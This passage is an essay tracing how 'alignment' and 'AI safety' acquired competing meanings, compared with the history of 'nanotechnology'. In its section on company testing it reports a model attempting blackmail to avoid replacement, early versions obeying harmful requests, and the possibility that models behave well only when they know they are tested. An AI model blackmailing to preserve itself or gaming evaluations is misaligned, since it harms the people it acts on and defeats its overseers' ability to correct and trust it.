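Christiano was less convincing when he equated his definition with MIRI's first one, arguing that doing what the user wants is an example of a beneficial goal. That is true for most users, but an AI that reliably helps a swindler is aligned in his sense and not in MIRI's.

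The word spread while they were arguing. According to davidad, it took off when Shah started an alignment newsletter in April 2018 and the Alignment Forum, a website for researchers, opened that July. Wikipedia's editors adopted the term in April 2020, and Brian Christian's popular book *The Alignment Problem* came out that October. The forum's entry *Friendly artificial intelligence* notes that "AI alignment" replaced that name from around 2015 and is itself "the subject of much debate."

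### Four present meanings

People now use "alignment" in at least four senses. One is Christiano's "intent alignment", which means that the AI tries to do what a particular person or group wants.

In a second sense, often called value alignment, the AI pursues good ends no matter who gives it orders. Krueger describes this in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* as acting in accordance with "my values," which leaves open whose values those should be. He thinks value alignment matters much more for an AI that acts on its own than for one that only follows instructions. A translation program can do its job without sharing its user's values, but someone who lets an AI run their affairs may find that its values differ slightly from their own and be unable to take back control.

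Others use "alignment" for the whole technical problem of existential safety, which Bensinger calls "outcome alignment." It includes boxing, monitoring and anything else that makes powerful AI turn out well. An AI that wanted to kill everyone but could never do it might be a success in this sense, though it would be a clear failure of intent alignment. Some people even use the word for the community of researchers who work on the problem.

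The fourth sense, the most commercial, is training a product to behave as its developer wishes. Krueger dates its rise to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 had learned only to continue text. A user could get the French for "apple" by typing a short list of fruits with their translations and leaving the last translation blank, but the model needed further training to follow a plain request reliably.

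In 2022 OpenAI reported that it had trained versions of GPT-3 on example answers written by people and on people's ratings of answers, and described this as aligning language models with what users intend. Raters preferred the answers of one of these versions, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), to those of the original, with 175 billion. AI companies now had a commercial reason to work on alignment in this sense.

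Krueger writes that researchers then began to use "alignment" for getting language models to do what we want, whereas it had previously meant getting them to *want* to do what we want. Christiano would not call a model misaligned if it fails at a task because it lacks the necessary knowledge. In his view, teaching a model to understand instructions better improves its ability, while teaching it to follow instructions it already understands improves its alignment.

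Even "intent alignment" is now used more loosely. Christiano had defined it by what the AI is trying to do. Krueger insists in one part of his essay that alignment concerns only what an AI wants, but later in the essay he defines intent alignment as the AI behaving "as intended."

### A swindler's assistant and a tenant's refusal

Suppose a company sets up a model to phone pensioners and talk them out of their savings, and the model does as instructed. In a second case, a tenant asks a chatbot to help her write to her landlord about a broken boiler, and it refuses because its developer has told it not to give legal help.

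| Meaning of "alignment" | Model that swindles pensioners for its operator | Chatbot that refuses the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | Aligned with the operator | Aligned with the developer but not with the tenant |
| Good values | Misaligned | Depends on whether the refusal is right |
| Existential safety | Hardly relevant, unless the operator turns to something far deadlier | Hardly relevant |
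| Product behaves as its developer wishes | Misaligned if the developer forbids fraud | Aligned |

In either case, intent alignment depends on whose intent counts. Christiano's definition has one operator, but a chatbot often has a developer, a business that builds a service on it and a member of the public who uses that service. OpenAI's public rules for its models rank the company's own rules first, then the business's instructions, then the user's. Under this ranking, the chatbot should refuse the tenant's request, but that doesn't show she was wrong to make it.

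The swindler's assistant is a harder case for people who care mainly about extinction. They fear powerful models that disobey their operators, so they might be relieved that this one obeys. But the same obedience would help an operator who wanted to start a pandemic. Bensinger thought one advantage of limiting "alignment" to obedience was that it made this danger plain. He also reported Yudkowsky's worry that idealistic young researchers might conclude that alignment was about making AI useful to powerful people, and go elsewhere to work on making it good.

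### Aiming an AI and choosing its goals

In *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?*, a blogger who writes as Roko proposed two new words for the alignment problem. "Aimability" means getting an AI to do what its creator or user intends, whether that is good or bad. "Goalcraft" means choosing the goals that would lead to the best outcomes.

Roko had asked people on Twitter which of the two things "alignment" meant, and reported that they were "relatively evenly split." The post doesn't include the percentages, the number of voters or the wording of the questions. Respondents chose to take part and were probably mostly Roko's followers. The polls show that both meanings were common among the people who answered, but not how common either was among researchers.

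*Don't call it AI alignment*, by a writer named Gil, describes another informal poll, in which people were apparently asked whether they would want an AI devoted entirely to utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize total wellbeing. About 30% voted yes and 70% no. The poll didn't record voters' philosophies, but Gil guessed that over two-thirds belonged to the effective altruism movement or similar groups, where utilitarianism is popular, and that more than a quarter of the utilitarians had voted no. Although the poll didn't cover what people meant by "alignment," if many utilitarians don't want an AI that follows utilitarianism, "aligned with human values" doesn't describe any agreed set of goals.

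Roko argued that using one word for both problems hides this disagreement. Two people can agree that alignment is going well while one means that models follow instructions and the other means that their goals are good. Roko compared this to a field called "Gud Car Studies" that studied both car engines and where to drive. Researchers would be drawn to the engines, where they could improve a measurement and publish a paper. If nobody had a name for choosing the destination, someone unscrupulous might end up choosing it.

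"Alignment" is ambiguous, but it is less clear that the ambiguity caused the neglect. Roko's post mentions a separate field, AI ethics, where people argue about what AI should do. Researchers may also prefer aimability because it is easier to test, whatever anyone calls it.

The two problems are also harder to separate than engines and destinations. Russell wanted machines that learn what people want and remain unsure about it, so part of choosing the goal would happen while the machine was running. Soares and Fallenstein wanted systems that let programmers correct their mistakes, which would include mistakes about goals. An AI aligned in Christiano's sense should help its operator think about what to ask for. Still, a researcher working on any of these can say which part of the problem a result addresses, which isn't clear from the word "alignment" alone.

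Gil proposed replacing "alignment" with "AI safety," and using "AI control" for the technical part. This would bring back "AI control," the name Christiano had given up in 2017, along with all the meanings "safety" had picked up.

### "AI existential safety" and "AI notkilleveryoneism"

Bensinger preferred "AGI existential safety" for the overall goal, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. He called it the most popular relatively unambiguous term, and would keep "alignment" for the technical side. "Existential safety" also covers laws and treaties, which can reduce the danger without changing any AI system's goals. Dai pointed out that this term is ambiguous too, because many listeners will think only of extinction and not of permanent catastrophes that humanity survives.

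"AI notkilleveryoneism" began as a half-joking way to avoid that problem, because nobody could easily use it for self-driving cars or polite chatbots. Christiano found the proposal amusing and was sympathetic to it as a name for research on reducing the risk that an AI deliberately kills everyone. But he pointed out that "alignment" had never meant only that. Russell, MIRI and Christiano himself had all defined it more broadly. In his view, the community had been bad at defining its terms from the start, and nobody had taken a clear term from it and corrupted it.

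Because the name is a joke, a government would hesitate to open an Institute for AI Notkilleveryoneism. The name was also made to exclude everything else, so other researchers have little reason to join.

Soares had no better replacement. He said he usually described himself as caring about "alignment," but that the word was "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill" and he might need a new one soon. On a semantic treadmill, people adopt a new word to escape the associations of an old one, and the new word gradually acquires them too.

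Soares disliked "safety" because people might count a harmless but useless AI as a success. He himself called an AI "safe" if it had no more than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought even this was very hard to achieve with an AI powerful enough to matter, and that anyone who managed it could probably lower the risk much further. A journalist who heard him call such a system "safe" would badly misunderstand him, so he had good reason to want another word.

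### What AI companies test as alignment

Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a report that included a long "alignment assessment." The testers looked for hidden goals, deceptive reasoning, flattery of users and attempts to sabotage safeguards. In one test, the model read fictional company emails saying that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer replacing it was having an affair. It tried to blackmail him in 84% of runs, even when the emails said the new model shared its values. The researchers who first wrote about alignment had worried about just this sort of behavior.

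The same assessment also counted as misalignment the willingness of early versions of the model to obey operators who asked for harmful things, including help planning terrorist attacks. Christiano's definition would leave this problem out, because a model that obeys in this way is trying to do what its operator wants. Anthropic reported that further training had largely fixed it.

That August, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of tests they had run on each other's models, which they called an alignment evaluation exercise. Anthropic tested for flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things. It found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with simulated misuse than it had expected. OpenAI tested whether Claude models put higher-ranked instructions first and resisted tricks, and whether they schemed or made up facts. On some factual questions,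 the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

Making up facts is mostly a failure of alignment in the fourth sense. A model that gives a wrong date of birth may be doing its best, like the assistant who bought apples. But it isn't behaving as its developer wishes, which is far easier for the developer to measure than what the model is trying to do.

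Krueger calls the difficulty of telling whether a system is aligned "the assurance problem." Trial-and-error training, which he compares to teaching a dog tricks with treats, doesn't reveal what goals the model has learned. A model that behaves well in every test may have the goal of helping, or it may have learned what testers like to see. Krueger writes that when companies call a model aligned, they mean it seems aligned to them.

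In January 2026 Anthropic published a document it calls a constitution, which describes the character it wants Claude to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI. It also asks Claude to have good values of its own, and to refuse if Anthropic itself requests something seriously wrong. A model could not meet both requests by obedience alone, so Anthropic is trying to train one model to be aligned in more than one sense.

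## How far the two cases are alike

Drexler has a place in both histories. Drexler (2018), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, told a London audience that he had discussed AI safety around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky said he should write the ideas up, and he took nearly thirty years to do it. (A recollection from 2018 can't show whether the two men used the phrase "AI safety" at the time.)

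Drexler complained that other people had taken a valuable word, "nanotechnology", broadened it and excluded its earlier meaning. The table compares the three terms on each part of that complaint and on what happened afterwards. The "older meaning" is the one whose users complained. For "nanotechnology" that is the manufacturing definition, and for the two AI terms it is work to keep very powerful AI from causing a catastrophe.

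| Question | "Nanotechnology" | "AI safety" | "Alignment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who used the word earlier? | Taniguchi, for precision machining | Engineers used "safety"; who first used "AI safety" is disputed | Sociologists, and two authors who wrote of "value alignment" in 2002 |
| Who made it valuable? | Drexler, then the NNI's advocates | Existential safety researchers, then governments and AI companies | Russell, MIRI and Christiano, then OpenAI |
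| Who gained by widening it? | Scientists, agencies, companies and, at first, the futurists | Existential safety researchers at first, later companies and people who work on everyday harms | Mainly AI companies and researchers who train language models |
| Was the older meaning later excluded? | Yes, in the United States in 2003 | No, though the US government dropped the word | No |
| Did its users adopt a new name? | Yes, several | Some did | Some did |
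| Does the thing named exist yet? | No | The work exists, but nobody knows how to make much more powerful AI safe | Partly, in present models |

### A coined word and two ordinary ones

"Nanotechnology" was unfamiliar when *Engines of Creation* came out, so many readers learned its meaning from Drexler. "Safety", however, was already a common word, and an engineer who first heard of "AI safety" in 2015 could assume that it meant what safety meant in her own work. It is hard to accuse her of taking anything from Yudkowsky, since she might never have heard of him.

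"Alignment" was an ordinary word too. *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* (2025), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, describes an earlier sociological sense that seems to match the one now used for AI. The post finds no sign that Yudkowsky borrowed that sense, and supposes that he thought of "alignment" as normal English. Drexler probably didn't know of Taniguchi's term either. But precision engineers kept using "nanotechnology" in their own way, and the official definition grew out of their usage, whereas sociologists are not competing with anybody for AI alignment funding.

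The words also became valuable in different ways. Much of the public appeal of "nanotechnology" came from machines that nobody had built, while "safety" appeals to almost everyone before they know what it covers. Existential safety researchers can fairly claim to have built the early field, but they have a weaker claim than Drexler to have made its name attractive.

### Who gained by widening the words

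In both cases, people who later complained about the term's broad meaning had helped to broaden it. The futurists opened their conferences to mainstream scientists, and Krueger remembers existential safety researchers stretching the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make their work respectable. One drawback, he writes in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, was that people began to divide the field into "short-term safety" and "long-term safety," which presupposed that any danger of extinction was far off.

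Drexler said that scientists had taken his word "nanotechnology" because they wanted its prestige. Yudkowsky instead guessed that people who scorned his cause were broadening its vocabulary to destroy it. Mike Solana, a vice president at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, made an accusation closer to Drexler's. Albergotti quotes him as saying that a "purposeful confusion of terms" benefits people who are obsessed with diversity programs and good at navigating bureaucracies. Solana often criticizes how technology companies moderate content, and the article gives no evidence for his claim about motive. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, blamed nobody. He advised people to name the particular danger they meant, such as deepfakes, and guessed that the word "safety" was already about as broad as it would get.

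AI companies have gained most from a loose meaning of "alignment." Krueger lists several confusions over the word in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* and notes that they all make the situation seem better than it is. For instance, a listener may not realize that a company has called its model aligned only because the model behaved well in tests.

The vagueness of "nanotechnology" mostly misled people about products. It made sunscreen sound more exciting than it was, and later made some harmless products sound dangerous. An investor misled by the word could lose money, whereas a government that misunderstood "aligned" might let a company put a model in charge of something the government would otherwise have kept under human control.

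### People who have compared the two fields

In a 2025 online discussion, Mitchell Porter, who has followed both subjects for decades, wrote that Drexler's vision of nanotechnology and Yudkowsky's vision of friendly AI had developed in similar ways until routine work on nanotubes and graphene pushed Drexler's ideas into the background and AI became a sensation. He wanted somebody to write a serious history that ran from Gerard O'Neill, who planned space colonies in the 1970s and was one of Drexler's mentors, through Drexler to Yudkowsky. In another comment, he wrote that Drexler and Yudkowsky had each made a single technology the key to the whole future.

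Porter also suggested that Drexler's circle held back from seeking support because they feared their technology could cause extinction. By 2025, he joked, extinction risk was just "part of the price of doing business." Porter's explanation doesn't fit Drexler very well. In 1992 Drexler asked Congress to take molecular manufacturing seriously, and he argued that its dangers made research more urgent.

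In his 2018 talk, Drexler said that for years people could talk about nanotechnology but not about advanced AI, and that "now it's the other way around." He called this a movement of the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can discuss without losing respectability. His own career supports this to some extent, since he had given much the same talk at OpenAI and DeepMind. Some of Yudkowsky's readers had come to find Drexler's subject embarrassing. *For FAI*, a post on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, asks whether advocates of friendly AI should keep using molecular nanotechnology to illustrate what a powerful AI could do. It says that such talk set off "every crackpot alarm I have," which is much the same worry that chemists had once had about Drexler.

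These comparisons are about ideas and reputations, but at least one person has also applied the history of "nanotechnology" to the name "AI safety." In an online discussion about what to call the field, a participant warned that students signing up for a class on AI safety wouldn't know whether to expect robot accidents or the alignment problem. The participant called nanotechnology "a classic case of a diluted research path" and suggested asking Drexler for advice. Another participant, who wanted to talk about "AI accidents" instead, thought people were unlikely to confuse robot mishaps with the problems they cared about.

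Someone else in that debate could have replied that a successful word can expect to have its meaning diluted. A commenter in a different discussion, about "alignment," made roughly this argument. Anyone who wants a popular word for catastrophic risk must first make the idea of catastrophic risk popular, the commenter wrote, and should expect people to water the word down in the meantime. This fits the 1990s fairly well, when "nanotechnology" reached Congress partly because so many people had found a use for the word.

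An article in The Conversation treats the NNI as a model for AI. It praises the nanotechnology field for consulting many non-experts and for producing shared standards and international partnerships that helped the technology thrive. Drexler would hardly call the initiative open, because it funded nothing on molecular manufacturing. But the article is about managing the risks of products such as nanoparticles, and an initiative could do that well while treating him badly.

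Both stories of a stolen word have critics. Christiano denied that one community had used "alignment" in a pure sense until another corrupted it. Jones, in a comment at The New Atlantis, had called the equivalent story about nanotechnology a "futurists' fable." They objected on similar grounds, so if both are right, the two cases are alike in a way that suits neither Drexler nor Yudkowsky. On the word itself, Jones's objection is weaker, because "nanotechnology" did have one dominant meaning in the American press before 2000, whereas "alignment" had several meanings from the start.

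Others accept that the words have similar histories but think the dangers differ. In a discussion of Porter's comparison, one participant argued that runaway replicators would be a danger only if someone wanted to destroy the world, since nobody else has a reason to build them. An AI could become dangerous without anybody intending it. This difference affects how much harm a confused vocabulary could do, but not who has a claim to the words.

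### Arguing about something that exists

In *Frankenstein and the Gray Goo*, D.H. (2025) describes *Engines of Creation* as a book about a technology so powerful that it might enter a runaway feedback loop, evolve beyond human control and leave behind anyone who failed to get on board. The blogger admits to deliberately using the language people now use for AI. D.H. thinks that machines that build copies of themselves and AI systems that write code for better AI systems both appeal to a certain kind of mind, and that the appeal makes it easy to overlook the assumptions involved.

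That is a reasonable warning, but there is much more evidence for the feedback loop in AI than for the one in assemblers. By 2018 Drexler could point to AI programs that designed neural networks better than human experts did. Nobody has built an assembler that could make even one part of another assembler. According to a critic of his forecasting record, Drexler predicted in 1995 that complete assemblers would exist by about 2026, and that date has now arrived.

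Researchers can also test an AI system, whereas Drexler and Smalley had nothing comparable to examine in 2003. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in Anthropic's test, and although people could argue about whether the test was realistic, the attempt did happen. Stanciuc reported that AI agents broke into companies in 2026.

Yet these tests cover only existing systems, and Krueger gives two reasons why the results may not carry over to much more capable ones. A more capable system may recognize that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. Companies also plan to have AI design its own successors, which could work quite differently from current models. Believers and skeptics therefore still have to extrapolate about extinction, as people did about assemblers, though they can check their predictions against a new model every few months.

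AI products may also make the word "AI" harder to give up. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* argues that nanotechnology survived the failure of its most famous image, the tiny robot, because its useful products didn't depend on that image. Television makers, for example, sell nanocrystals called quantum dots under the name QLED. The name "artificial intelligence," by contrast, has been tied to a claim about thinking machines since the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference. ChatGPT made that claim seem believable, and it is also the product OpenAI sells. The essay adds that the US government spent about $45 billion on nanotechnology over 25 years, while investors in AI have put in at least ten times as much and may be less patient.

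The argument seems right about "AI," but it doesn't extend to "safety" or "alignment." Britain's institute kept studying loss of control after changing one word in its name. Krueger recalls a researcher who told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff." He thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. People who test models for dangerous behavior can call their work security, evaluation or reliability and keep running the same experiments.

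### Inside the institutions

Drexler's circle had conferences, an institute and many readers, but no place in the NNI. People who use "AI safety" in its older sense are much better placed. Some train and test models at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others evaluate the companies' models at organizations such as the nonprofit METR. Krueger helped start the British government's institute, and Christiano helped develop the training methods that turned language models into products.

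Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Open Philanthropy, 2017) examines why some young fields grow and others don't. He chose his cases partly because they resembled the young field of AI risk research. One of them was molecular nanotechnology, which he discussed together with cryonics, the practice of freezing dead people in the hope that future doctors can revive them. In both fields, he wrote, advocates sought popular attention before they had done much technical work, and they were dismissive of scientists in neighboring fields. Those scientists then did "boundary work" to keep the advocates out.

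Muehlhauser was very unsure that any of this had slowed the two fields. Both ideas may simply have been too hard to carry out. He also wrongly thought that President Bush had created the NNI in 2003, when Clinton had announced it three years earlier. But his account still offers a practical warning to a movement that needs experts' cooperation. Existential safety researchers could easily have ended up in Drexler's position. Yudkowsky wrote for the public for years, and Krueger says that many AI researchers thought it silly to talk about an AI system's goals.

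Their history may have more in common with Muehlhauser's main case, bioethics. In the 1960s, heart transplants and scandals over medical experiments raised ethical questions that American doctors' organizations mostly preferred to leave to individual doctors. Theologians and philosophers began working on these questions full-time and calling themselves bioethicists. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools required one in the first two years, and taught it largely from the bioethicists' books. These outsiders had become the experts because they had prepared for questions the profession had neglected.

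Before GPT-3, most AI researchers weren't working on how to make a system do what its users want. When language models made this a commercial problem, people who had worried that AI could cause human extinction already had a name for it and some methods to try. Drexler never had a similar opportunity, because chemists were already the accepted experts on which reactions work and had no unsolved problem that required his help.

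A place inside an institution isn't permanent, however. Axios (2025) reported in February that the Trump administration was targeting the US AI Safety Institute in its mass firings of probationary employees. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because it was new. Researchers at a company depend on an employer that benefits when the public takes "aligned" to mean something better than a good test result. They can influence how the company trains its models without having much say over its advertising.

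### What would count as exclusion in AI

In 2003 Congress kept the word "nanotechnology" and its funding, but dropped the study of molecular manufacturing. The equivalent in AI would be for a law, funder or standards body to keep the name "AI safety" but define it to exclude work on extinction or loss of human control. Adding bias to the list of harms would not be equivalent, because existential safety would still be on the list. Closing a safety program might do more damage, but it would not let one group keep the name while excluding another.

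By this test, Britain did nearly the reverse. Its renamed institute still covers loss of control but no longer covers bias or, according to Fortune (2025), the spread of disinformation. People who had used "safety" for everyday harms lost their place, and the institute's name no longer included the word. California's law and most of the leading companies' frameworks also focus on catastrophes, so their definitions are more likely to leave out a biased hiring program than a rogue superintelligence.

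The United States comes closest to exclusion. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety." Axios noted that the staff of the American institute had not been invited. The Commerce Department later renamed the institute and left loss of human control off its list of tasks.

The consortium of companies, universities and other organizations that advised the institute on measurement lost "safety" from its name in 2026. FedScoop reported that the consortium had grown from about 200 members to about 280, though it was unclear what it had been doing. NIST, the federal standards agency that runs the consortium, said existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. The agency also restarted a group on chemical and biological security.

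The government therefore dropped the word and at least played down one of the subjects it had covered. For a researcher who studies loss of control and needs a federal partner, that can be as harmful as a definition that excludes her work. But she can still call her work AI safety, and no federal program is using the name for something else. CBS News reported in September 2026 that the White House had not published its framework for testing advanced models, so this account may be incomplete. No law or major funder is known to have kept the name "AI safety" while excluding existential safety from its definition.

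The equivalent for "alignment" would be a company that kept its alignment team but told it to stop looking for hidden goals and deception. The tests that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2025 still covered such behavior.

Exclusion can also happen without a law or a grant program. According to a history by a supporter of cryonics, which Muehlhauser cites with a warning about bias, scientists who study the freezing of living tissue changed their professional societies' bylaws to keep cryonicists out, and passed over colleagues associated with cryonics when making promotions. There is no sign of such a rule at the main AI conferences. Safety papers have become much more common there, but very few are mainly about the dangers that worry existential safety researchers. Reviewers may be turning such papers away, or researchers may be writing few of them or publishing them elsewhere. To find out,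 someone would have to compare the papers submitted to the conferences with those accepted.
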